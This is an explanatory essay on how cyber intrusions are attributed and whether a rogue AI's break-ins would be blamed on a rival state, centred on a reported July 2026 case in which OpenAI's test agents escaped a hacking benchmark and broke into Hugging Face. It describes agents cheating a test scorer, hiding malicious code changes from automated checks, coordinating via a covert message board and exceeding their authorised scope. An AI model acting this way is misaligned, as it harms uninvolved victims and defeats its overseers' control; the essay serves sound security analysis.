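# Would a rogue AI's intrusions be mistaken for a rival state's?

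## How investigators tie an intrusion to a state or a criminal group

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion, an unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, and on whose orders. Police need it to charge anyone, and governments need it to accuse another state, impose sanctions or retaliate in kind. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, date the first large campaign of one state against another to 1998, when American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a spying operation against US government networks that they eventually tied to Russia. Investigators have since developed methods suited to the intruders they faced, namely intelligence services, armies, criminal gangs and political activists.

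Some intruders are now AI systems. If a government ordered the intrusion, it is a state-directed AI operation, and investigators can still ask which government was responsible. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts in ways no person or government ordered, can also break into other people's systems. Investigators might then conclude from oddities in the evidence that the source is not a state, or they might mistake those oddities for a rival state's new capability.

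### From the first alert to the public accusation

Rid and Buchanan, who held group sessions with working analysts, describe attribution as having three levels. On the technical level, analysts ask how the intruder got in. On the operational level, they ask what the attack as a whole looked like and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. On the strategic level, senior analysts and officials ask who is responsible and why. The work usually starts with technical traces, but a spy's report or a tense moment between two countries can start it at the strategic level.

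One well-documented case is WannaCry, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them) that spread quickly to computers around the world in May 2017. Nobody needed an expert to notice it, since the demand for money appeared on the screen.

Most investigations begin with a faint trace called an "indicator of compromise". It may be a single item, such as a domain name, an IP address (the number that locates a computer on the internet) or a hash. A hash is a signature computed from a file, and it stays the same as long as the file does, so a match exposes a known malicious program. The indicator may also be a combination of actions, such as a run of deceptive emails to junior staff followed by remote logins from their machines to others. Such combinations sometimes point to an intruder whom analysts have seen before.

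The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, explains how investigators linked the WannaCry code to a government. Analysts compared WannaCry with malware from earlier intrusions, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. They found shared functions and encryption keys, as well as built-in domains controlled by a single computer or group of computers.

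Those similarities linked the intrusions to one another but did not identify the intruders. At the operational level, the FBI traced the accounts behind the attacks, using about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts and some 85 formal requests to foreign countries. It repeatedly found the same devices, aliases and IP addresses. Private security companies had already named the intruders the Lazarus Group. Analysts class it as an advanced persistent threat (APT) group, a named and tracked set of skilled intruders, usually tied to a state.

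The alias "Kim Hyon Woo" recurred in the accounts that the group used against Sony and the Bangladeshi bank. Investigators connected it to accounts that Park used under his own name. SecurityWeek lists shared access to files and common names and IP addresses among the links. It also mentions a résumé describing Park as a developer skilled in the programming language behind many of the group's tools.

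The strategic step, from Park to a state, relied on his employer, Chosun Expo. He had worked there for over a decade, and it was a front company for the North Korean government with ties to one of its hacking organisations. Investigators had already linked the malware to accounts, the accounts to an alias, and the alias to Park. Prosecutors filed the complaint on 8 June 2018, thirteen months after the outbreak, and unsealed it that September. When the US Department of Justice announced the charge, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin spoke of holding "the regime accountable". However, the charge named one programmer, and the affidavit aimed only to show probable cause, a lower bar than proof at trial.

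Anyone with the samples could check the malware comparison, but the link to Pyongyang depended on a particular person's career. Rid and Buchanan argue that uncertainty tends to grow as the analysis moves from the technical to the political. Logs can show how an intruder entered, while investigators have to form hypotheses about the motive. Rid and Buchanan also warn that limited time reduces the quality of attribution, because in a crisis politics may move faster than the investigation. Thirteen months would be a long wait for an answer during a power grid outage.

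A victim may also never investigate an intrusion. How much effort victims put in depends largely on the damage, and a company that sees no obvious harm may patch the vulnerability and do nothing more. If a rogue AI's early intrusions did little damage, investigators might have no record of them to compare with a later, more damaging one.

### The Diamond Model

Analysts often record what they know and don't know about an intrusion using the model in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a report for the US Department of Defense. The model treats an intrusion as a series of events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim, and these four elements are the corners of the diamond. Capability covers tools and techniques, including ones as simple as guessing passwords by hand. Infrastructure covers servers,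 domains, email accounts and anything else that carries command and control, the channel through which an intruder sends instructions to machines it has taken over.

"The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" represents an event as a list of pairs, E = ⟨(adversary, c₁), (capability, c₂), (infrastructure, c₃), (victim, c₄), …⟩, where each c is the analyst's confidence in that entry. Other entries record the time, the attack's phase and result, and the resources it needed. The first four entries are the corners of the diamond, and in the basic model lines connect every pair of corners except adversary and victim. An analyst who starts with a victim's computer therefore has to reach the intruder through the tools or the infrastructure. Analysts call moving along these lines "pivoting". For example, malware on a victim's machine may contain a domain that leads to a server, and that server may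 have contacted other victims.

When an intrusion comes to light, investigators usually don't know who the adversary is. Caltagirone and colleagues divide the adversary into the *operator*, who conducts the intrusion, and the *customer*, who stands to benefit. The two may be the same person. In WannaCry, Park was one of the operators and the North Korean state was the customer. The distinction is useful because one customer can employ several operators who use different tools, and their intrusions would otherwise look unrelated.

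In an intrusion by a rogue AI, the operator would be software and there might be no customer. The Diamond Model's axioms tend to imply that there is one. Under these axioms, adversaries seek to compromise systems "to further their intent and satisfy their needs", and some relationship, however distant, always exists between adversary and victim. Analysts using the model are also meant to treat an empty entry as a gap in knowledge and keep searching. That is good practice when a customer exists, but when none does, an analyst who keeps searching will still find candidates, because most important victims have a rival who would have wanted to steal from them.

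The diamond model can still be applied to AI, provided the analyst thinks to put a machine in the adversary corner. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI systems outside human control, to their knowledge the first use of a profiling framework on a non-human intruder. They described an agent that escapes its original environment and gathers resources, and an agent that an institution has deployed legitimately but that exceeds its intended limits.

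### What each kind of evidence can carry

Malware authors reuse code because rewriting it is slow, so shared code can link one intrusion to another. Rare code is stronger evidence of a link, while code in common use doesn't help identify anyone. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with a later spying tool, Duqu. Few people could have had that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same programmers wrote both. Even rare code may identify only a supplier. The security company FireEye found what it called "digital quartermasters", who provide the same software to several affiliated groups.

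Servers and domains are often more useful, because intruders reuse them to save money and effort. A rented server can yield registration details and logs, a server the intruder owns may reveal a location, and a hijacked machine mostly identifies another victim. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin imagines an attacker in Greece who reaches a US military computer in San Francisco through the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. To trace the attack from Arkansas to Greece, investigators need the internet provider's logs, which it may keep only briefly, and then access to the woman's machine. If the next computer is in a country that refuses to help, the trail can stop there.

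Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the catalogued steps of an intrusion. They are part of an intruder's tradecraft, which also includes its habits, tools and precautions. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes a catalogue called ATT&CK that lists the techniques of known groups. Analysts compare the steps in a new intrusion with those lists and look for the best match. According to *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), this practice assumes that each group has consistent, recognisable habits. Widely available attack tools, such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, had weakened that assumption before attackers used AI, because otherwise unrelated groups now take many of the same steps. Anyone planning a false flag, i.e. evidence planted to make an intrusion look like someone else's work, can also consult the public catalogue. Analysts must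 also judge where one group ends and another begins, and one company may see a single campaign where another sees two.

An intruder's working hours suggest a rough location. The analyst collects the times at which the intruder logged in, typed commands or compiled software, converts them to one time zone, and looks for a pattern that fits a working week. Suppose the activity falls between 01:00 and 09:00 Universal Time, thins out around 04:00 and stops at weekends. In Shanghai, which is eight hours ahead, this is a nine-to-five day with a break for lunch. US prosecutors used such a pattern in their 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers, whose malware checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. CrowdStrike, another security company, placed a group in Russia partly because the group had compiled most of its software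 during the Russian working day.

Timing evidence has limits. Singapore, Manila and Perth keep the same time as Shanghai, and anyone can work nights or reset a clock. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns easy to fake, although investigators widely use them to support a conclusion they already favour. An AI that works around the clock may leave no daily pattern. Constant activity day and night rules out one person working alone, but it fits a team working in shifts or an ordinary automated script just as well as an AI. An AI that somebody starts each morning and stops each evening would show that person's hours.

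Attackers can also fake language clues. In 2014 the Russian company Kaspersky reported on a spying tool called Careto, whose command servers were in Malaysia, Austria and several other countries where few people speak Spanish. The developers' machines had Spanish settings, and the code contained slang that the researchers thought a non-native speaker was unlikely to use. These clues are fairly good evidence of who wrote the words but weaker evidence of who employed the writer, partly because Spanish is the language of about twenty countries.

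An intruder's mistakes and precautions are also evidence. Rid and Buchanan's rule of thumb is that bureaucratic organisations with trained staff and set procedures make fewer mistakes than lone activists, so frequent typing errors suggest an amateur. An intruder who takes the time to alter the timestamps in a log shows both skill and some fear of the consequences.

The choice of victim is perhaps the most natural clue. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest a competitor or a state that helps its own companies, and military plans suggest an intelligence service. Occasionally the code shows what the intruders wanted, as when one spying operation searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Analysts also compare the intruder's effort with the target's value. According to Rid and Buchanan, an intruder that puts far more effort into a target than it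 is worth, or breaks into the same place again after succeeding, may belong to a large organisation with confused lines of command.

Bollinger and colleagues interpret nearly the same feature differently. From 14 interviews with practitioners in security, intelligence and AI, they concluded that excessive thoroughness, and state-level skill used for trivial aims, are among the best signs of an AI outside control. Both interpretations are reasonable. Large bureaucracies waste effort, and so would an AI that pursued a task without weighing the effort it took. An analyst's choice between them depends on which explanation the analyst already has in mind, and in an intelligence agency that has tracked foreign services for decades, that will more often be the bureaucracy.

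Motive is harder still to establish, because the damage an intruder causes may not be the damage it intended. Rid and Buchanan note that an intrusion that ends in a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident while the intruder was looking around. Investigators' own expectations then influence their conclusions. Rid and Buchanan suppose, for example, that a few Saudi Shia activists were behind the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Saudi investigators might then assume that Iran had directed them, even if the evidence for the link fell short. Investigators could make the same mistake about an intruder that nobody directs. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, argues that state backing is likely under a much narrower range of conditions than people commonly think, and proposes using those conditions to check technical attribution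 for false positives.

Secret intelligence can identify an attacker when the evidence on the victim's computers is not enough. The Moonlight Maze investigators combined digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings. Before the Sony attack, according to Lin, the United States had reportedly placed monitoring equipment in networks that North Korea might use, and the recordings helped to identify the attacker. Access to such intelligence is the main reason capable states attribute intrusions better than companies can.

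This kind of monitoring works best, though, against an expected intruder because, as Lin observes, someone must already have decided that a particular adversary is worth watching. Sensors in a rival's military networks might record nothing about a rogue AI that runs on rented computers elsewhere. Finding nothing is real evidence of the rival's innocence if officials have deep access to its networks, but if their access is patchy, they may conclude only that the rival has learned to hide.

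Secrecy also makes the result hard for outsiders to check. The US government blamed Russia in October 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee, and in December it released a technical report containing malware samples. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that the report still offered little forensic evidence for the accusation. Publishing more would have helped other experts test the finding, but the agencies might have lost their sources.

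### The usual marks of states, criminals and activists

Analysts have used many such cases to form a picture of how each kind of intruder behaves. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers by aims and means. States have large teams and deniable networks, criminals mostly want money, and hacktivists, who break into systems for a political or social cause, tend to have less money and skill. Caltagirone and colleagues also distinguish "smash and grab" intruders, who do not mind losing access, from persistent ones, who return after the victim has thrown them out. The table separates state spying from state sabotage and pre-positioning, which means gaining a foothold in a system for use in a later conflict.

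| Intruder | Pace | Length of stay | Targets | Demands | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage | Slow and quiet, to keep the access | Long; often returns after removal | Governments, defence firms, holders of political or industrial secrets | None | Avoids it |
| State sabotage or pre-positioning | Long preparation; damage sudden or gradual | Long before any damage, which may never come | Power, industry, military systems | Usually none | Varies; the state seldom admits its part |
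| Criminal extortion | Fast | Short, until the victim pays or shuts the intruder out | Anyone who may pay, including schools, hospitals and pipelines | Money | Contacts the victim; may threaten to publish |
| Hacktivism | Short bursts, often around an event | Short | Organisations the activists oppose | Political, or none | Seeks it through defaced websites and leaks |

These are tendencies, and some of the best-known cases don't fit them. WannaCry demanded money from every victim, as a criminal group would, but its creators worked for a state. In a later indictment, the US Department of Justice charged Park and two others as members of North Korean military intelligence units that "engaged in criminal hacking". The attack on Saudi Aramco disabled 30,000 workstations at once, and a group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed it, as activists might. The US defence secretary,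 Leon Panetta, later hinted that Iran was responsible. Lohn notes that criminal gangs sometimes include state hackers working on the side, and that some governments shelter or direct the gangs.

Investigators have learned from these cases to look for a state behind what seems to be a crime or a protest. The lesson is sound, but it gives them practice in finding a hidden state sponsor and hardly any in concluding that there was none.

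### Three judgements that can come apart

Faced with an intrusion that may be the work of an AI, an investigator has three separate things to decide:

- whether a machine is doing the work, i.e. whether software chooses the next step without a person at the keyboard;
- whether anybody ordered the intrusion;
- whose machine it is, i.e. which person or organisation set the AI running.

The usual scheme of attribution does not quite cover intrusions by rogue AIs. Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the human being who set the intrusion in motion, and to the party ultimately responsible. "Machine" here means a computer along the route of the attack, and finding it does not show whether a person or an AI was directing it. A later essay from the Hoover Institution describes the last step as identifying the organisation "(if any)" that directed the individual. This allows for an intruder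 whom no organisation directed, but still assumes that the intruder is an individual person.

According to Lin, attribution becomes a concern once investigators have decided that the trouble came from foul play, meaning intentional harm, and not from a fault or a user's error. A rogue AI's intrusion fits neither category well. If it steals one password after another and uses each to reach the next machine, the intrusion is plainly not a random malfunction, but this does not show that a person intended the harm.

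The evidence for the three judgements also comes from different places. The victim's logs may show signs that a machine is at work, such as continuous, inhumanly fast activity, but Bollinger and colleagues rate that sign lowest of the 12 traces they list because it is easy to mimic. Investigators have to trace ownership through accounts, payments and servers. To find out whether anyone gave an order, they need a record of what people asked the AI to do. That record is usually held by whoever ran the AI or by the inference provider, the company whose computers run the model and can log the requests sent to it. The victim may not have access to any of these records.

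Suppose a private company in a friendly country gives an AI system an ordinary task, and the system gets out of its test environment and into a defence ministry's research network. It works day and night at a speed no team could match, and the ministry's analysts conclude, correctly, that the intruder is an AI. They then rule out suspects as the table suggests. There is no ransom demand, so it is probably not a gang. Nobody has claimed the intrusion, so it is probably not activists. The files concern missile guidance and the effort is enormous, which leaves a state, and only one hostile state has both the interest and the engineers. Each step is sensible, but the analysts name the wrong owner and assume that someone ordered the intrusion, because their list of suspects does not include an AI that intrudes without being told to. The intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 is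 a chance to see how far real investigators avoid this mistake.

Analysts can make one of these mistakes without the other. If the company had been in the hostile state, they could have traced the AI to its true owner and still been wrong to say that the government had sent it. This kind of responsibility is hard to determine even when only humans are involved. In Lin's story, George belongs to a Russian crime group whose head, Sergey, has had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service. The friend complained about activity at a US military site in San Francisco, and neither of them mentioned computers. It is arguable whether that amounts to an order, but an investigator can at least look into the dinner. With a rogue AI, the investigator has to establish that no such conversation took place anywhere. A denial from the rival government is not enough, because a guilty government would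 also deny it.

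## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers that run its service. An agent is an AI model working through an agent harness, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep working on a task. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. For nine days after the break-in, neither company knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

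This intrusion is documented from both the attacker's and the victim's side, which makes it the best-documented case of a rogue AI breaking into someone else's systems. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew the source, so the disclosure shows what a capable defender concluded from the evidence alone. A forensic timeline followed on 27 July. OpenAI later published a technical report, and staff of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' written reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

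| July 2026 | What the agents did | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Reached the internet, took over an outside machine, found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | No sign that it suspected anything | Agents had earlier broken into an internal server; it had rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Cut off the intruders' access on the 13th | Nothing about the intrusion |
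| 16–17 | Remained active inside OpenAI's test environment | Disclosed an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Source still unknown | An alert led to an investigation, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Lost access as OpenAI shut down the tests | Confirmed that the stolen credentials matched | Recognised its own agents |
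| 21 | | | Told the public |

### What the defenders could see

The intruders got in by uploading a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's software then processed. They collected passwords and keys from the first machine and used them to reach other groups of servers. According to OpenAI's report, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories and took keys to Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

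Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals of 3,779 actions on the 9th, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The busiest day averaged more than five actions a minute.

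noze also gives each day a stage, from reconnaissance on the 10th to exfiltration and cleanup on the 13th. Laid out like this, the intrusion resembles a planned campaign. The agents' own records are messier. METR found that hundreds of agents piled in within hours of one agent's discovery, and that activity fell on the 12th partly because a large share of them stopped running at about 01:30 that morning. METR could not establish why they stopped. A defender watching from outside might reasonably have thought that the attacker had got what it came for.

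Most victims would not have had such a detailed record. The agents had taken over a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and they launched the intrusion from it. While shutting the intrusion down, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own. The agents had encrypted many of their files and commands. Hugging Face first tried to decipher them with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack material. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. With it, Hugging Face deciphered most of the files and commands and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

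The infrastructure gave the defenders much less evidence. The agents operated from many short-lived sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and ran their command and control through ordinary public web services. One channel was a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. The agents wrote instructions into it, and a small program on each captured machine checked it every five seconds, carried out any new instructions and uploaded the results there.

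The agents used other people's resources for almost everything, rather than renting servers or registering domains. The 14 credentials belonged to Hugging Face users who had accidentally exposed them, the system from which the agents launched the intrusion belonged to Modal's customer, and the storage space belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. An investigator who traced these resources to their owners would have found a series of uninvolved parties. Hugging Face even had to state in its timeline that the researchers who maintain ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had no part in running it at OpenAI.

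The timing was misleading too, because the break-in fell on a Saturday and Sunday, and human intruders often choose weekends, when fewer people are on duty. The weekend was a coincidence in this case. OpenAI had restarted its tests on Tuesday 7 July, and the agents took until Saturday to find a way in.

### Hugging Face's first explanation

Hugging Face got the first of an investigator's three judgements right almost at once. Its notice of 16 July described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", apparently built on a harness for security research. Both statements were correct. The company had recovered a log of what the agents did, which was better evidence for them than speed, the sign that Bollinger and colleagues rated lowest.

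Hugging Face admitted that it did not know which model had powered the agents. It considered either a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In both cases, an outsider would be misusing somebody else's model. The true explanation, which Hugging Face did not list, was that OpenAI was running its own models with the safety filters switched off. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, and a smaller part came from the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

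In its notice, Hugging Face never raises the possibility that nobody ordered the attack. It refers to an "attacker", an "actor" and an "adversary", and says it has gone to law enforcement. According to the news site The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face also warns that AI tools lower the cost of "running a broad, patient, multi-stage campaign", which assumes that someone is running the campaign.

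This assumption can shape how investigators read evidence. Hugging Face, for example, wrote that its analysis had separated "genuine impact from decoy activity", which implies that the intruder did some things to mislead the defenders. Some of the agents' actions may have been decoys, but METR's account suggests that at least part of the noise came from hundreds of agents repeating one another's attempts and exploring wherever they could.

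Hugging Face wrote the notice three days after regaining control, so it would be unfair to read too much into it. Its staff may have discussed ideas that they did not publish. They also had little practical reason to ask whether anyone had ordered the attack, because they had to fix the same vulnerabilities and replace the same passwords either way. Hugging Face assumed that a person was behind the attack but named no country or criminal group.

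Several clues pointed to an AI taking a hacking test. The launchpad was running CyberGym, a public test of AI systems' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to CyberGym and a similar test, ExploitGym. Hugging Face also found the network name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. According to METR, Hugging Face's systems had turned some of the agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

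Before OpenAI came forward, each of these clues had an ordinary explanation, though they fit together well in hindsight. Criminals use research tools, and a company's server in the logs usually means that the company is another victim. Worked examples of attacks on real software would interest a spy or a thief as much as an AI looking for answers. Hugging Face did not publish the explanation that the agents were trying to cheat in a test until 27 July, after OpenAI had told it what the agents were.

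### What outsiders guessed before 21 July

Early coverage followed Hugging Face's lead. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations and referred to "the attacker's agents". Paganini's *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* (2026) and the news site The Stack also referred to attackers, as did *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. None of these reports opened by naming a suspect country. Forlini (2026), writing for *Fortune*, did mention China, but as the country of origin of the model the defenders had used.

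A handful of reports can't show that nobody suspected a state, and officials who did would probably have kept it to themselves. But there are good reasons an accusation would not have come quickly. Hugging Face had published nothing that pointed to a country, such as malware reused from an earlier state operation, a language clue or a pattern of office hours. The victim was a private company that reported no tampering with its public models, so no government was under pressure to respond. Five days is also very little time compared with the thirteen months of the WannaCry case. Journalists also had a fresher story to cover, about American safety filters blocking an American company's requests for help defending itself.

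This is therefore weak evidence that investigators would resist blaming a state in a harder case, such as an intrusion into a defence ministry during a dispute with a rival.

### How the source came to light

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the intruders had touched its data. Its technical report dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July.

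On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on the company's internal package server, from which the agents were allowed to download software. OpenAI traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym but had not yet found a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had left in the storage account at Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to cancel and replace them.

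Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. The two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then strengthened the link by reporting that it had found the OpenAI hostname and the same storage account in its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

This was conventional attribution by matching indicators. It worked because each company held half of the matching evidence, but it also depended a good deal on luck. The alert on 19 July came from a separate break-in, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI states that this break-in played no part in the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped for good when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate on 19 July.

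### If OpenAI had not looked, or had not spoken

Without the alert, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname, and either it or the FBI would eventually have asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI would probably have found the answer, since it kept the agents' transcripts and had already traced an earlier disturbance on the same server to ExploitGym. The investigation would have taken longer but could still have succeeded.

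OpenAI's first answer might still have been wrong. On 17 July its staff thought the company might be a victim, so if a government had asked them that day whether they were responsible, they could have sincerely said no. Officials tend to sort denials into honest ones and lies, but an honest denial can be false if the developer does not yet know what its own agents have done.

Investigators would have faced a more serious obstacle if OpenAI had not cooperated. Hugging Face would have been left with an unidentified attacker who used AI, had stolen source code and keys, and had asked for nothing. The case would probably have stayed unsolved, with opinion divided between a capable criminal and a government's spies. Investigators might also have suspected the owner of the launchpad or the people who maintain the hacking tests. It is hard to see how they would have concluded that nobody had ordered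 the attack, because the best evidence for that was in the agents' instructions and reasoning, which OpenAI held.

Nationality also made the truth easier to accept. Schneier on Security predicts that if a Chinese company's model had carried out the same intrusion, "this would be an international crisis". The Chinese company would have had to persuade American officials that it had lost control of a test, using records that only it possessed. OpenAI, which had volunteered the information, had to persuade an American company that was already its supplier.

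### What the agents were after

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to search and summarise it, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program by using one particular flaw, and to prove it by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they could leave messages for one another on the package server by creating folders and writing the messages as the folder names. About 1,200 agents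 eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mostly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the program, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would contain clues. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

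METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other test runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
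| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 per cent by solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two aims are often hard to tell apart. Hugging Face's guess was fairly close, but the messages support METR's version, since most of the agents' joint projects before the attack were about deceiving the scorer.

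The usual question of who stood to gain would not have helped an investigator identify the intruder. Nobody profited from the theft. The agents stole the files mainly because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would mark a test, and an investigator could not have learned that from the files.

The messages would also have misled an investigator, because they contain assignments, deadlines, named "owners" of tasks, and orders to hold or stop. One agent, which called itself JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then coordinated other agents and assigned them separate parts of the attack. An intelligence service that intercepted these messages would have seen what looked like proof of a chain of command. The orders were real, but they came from other agents. OpenAI's original instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and many agents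 recognised that they were going beyond those instructions. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

The agents also hid some of what they did. They wrote innocuous descriptions for malicious changes to Hugging Face's code, and at least one looked for internet addresses that would pass for home connections. Rid and Buchanan treat this kind of care as a sign that an intruder fears the consequences. But METR found that when the agents hid something, they were nearly always trying to get past an automated check, and only rarely showed any interest in hiding from people. In its search, METR also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

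### Earlier activity that went unexplained

The agents had already accessed Hugging Face in May, before the July intrusion. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day another agent searched Hugging Face for the same file, using a credential that one of the site's users had exposed. On 26 May agents found six more exposed credentials, used them to create a repository on the platform, and set up a small program there that relayed their requests to the rest of the internet.

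OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion, and says it happened during unrelated research. At about the same time, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI mentions no query from Hugging Face in its account. It would not be surprising if Hugging Face never asked, since the agents were using real customers' credentials and ordinary features of the platform, and did no obvious damage.

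Hugging Face therefore seems to have had no earlier case to compare with July's, though a comparison might not have helped. An analyst who connected the May and July incidents would have seen an intruder return to the same victim after six weeks, again using borrowed credentials and the platform's own features as a relay. From a human intruder, that persistence would suggest a professional group with a lasting interest in Hugging Face. But the May agents had been looking for a missing file, and the July agents for a way to cheat in a test. They may have behaved alike only because OpenAI had trained them in similar ways.

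OpenAI had several chances to understand what was happening. On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing its research network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the package server crashed it, and the next day responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and repaired it, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the manufacturer. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance.

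### Assumptions that no longer hold

In its report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed in a straight line, or are limited by human attention and coordination. The advice is about defence, but analysts have relied on the same assumptions when attributing attacks. They have inferred a large, well-funded organisation from the amount of skilled work in an intrusion, and taken coordination between many operators as evidence that someone was in charge. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents did the coordinated work of a large team without any person having planned the attack.

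SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. Some of the usual kinds of evidence, such as logs, stolen credentials and shared storage accounts, still linked the intrusion to its source.

OpenAI also expects criminals and other attackers to copy what its agents did, and calls deliberate attacks by groups of agents "a credible near-term threat". In July 2026 there was hardly any precedent for a swarm of AI agents attacking a company. If OpenAI is right, an analyst who investigates such an attack a year later will have good reason to think that somebody ordered it, which will make it harder for the next victim to tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one.

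## Other intrusions by AI systems that nobody ordered

Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but several other organisations learned that an AI system had been inside their computers only when its developer told them weeks or months later. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google, OpenAI and the British government disclosed intrusions, or attempted ones, by AI agents they had been testing or training. A few defenders noticed something at the time, and their first explanations give some idea of whom an investigator would blame.

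### What developers found in their own records

After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each, a model was doing an exercise that, like ExploitGym, required it to retrieve a flag, in this case from a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the exercises, which the testing firm Irregular had built, left it connected.

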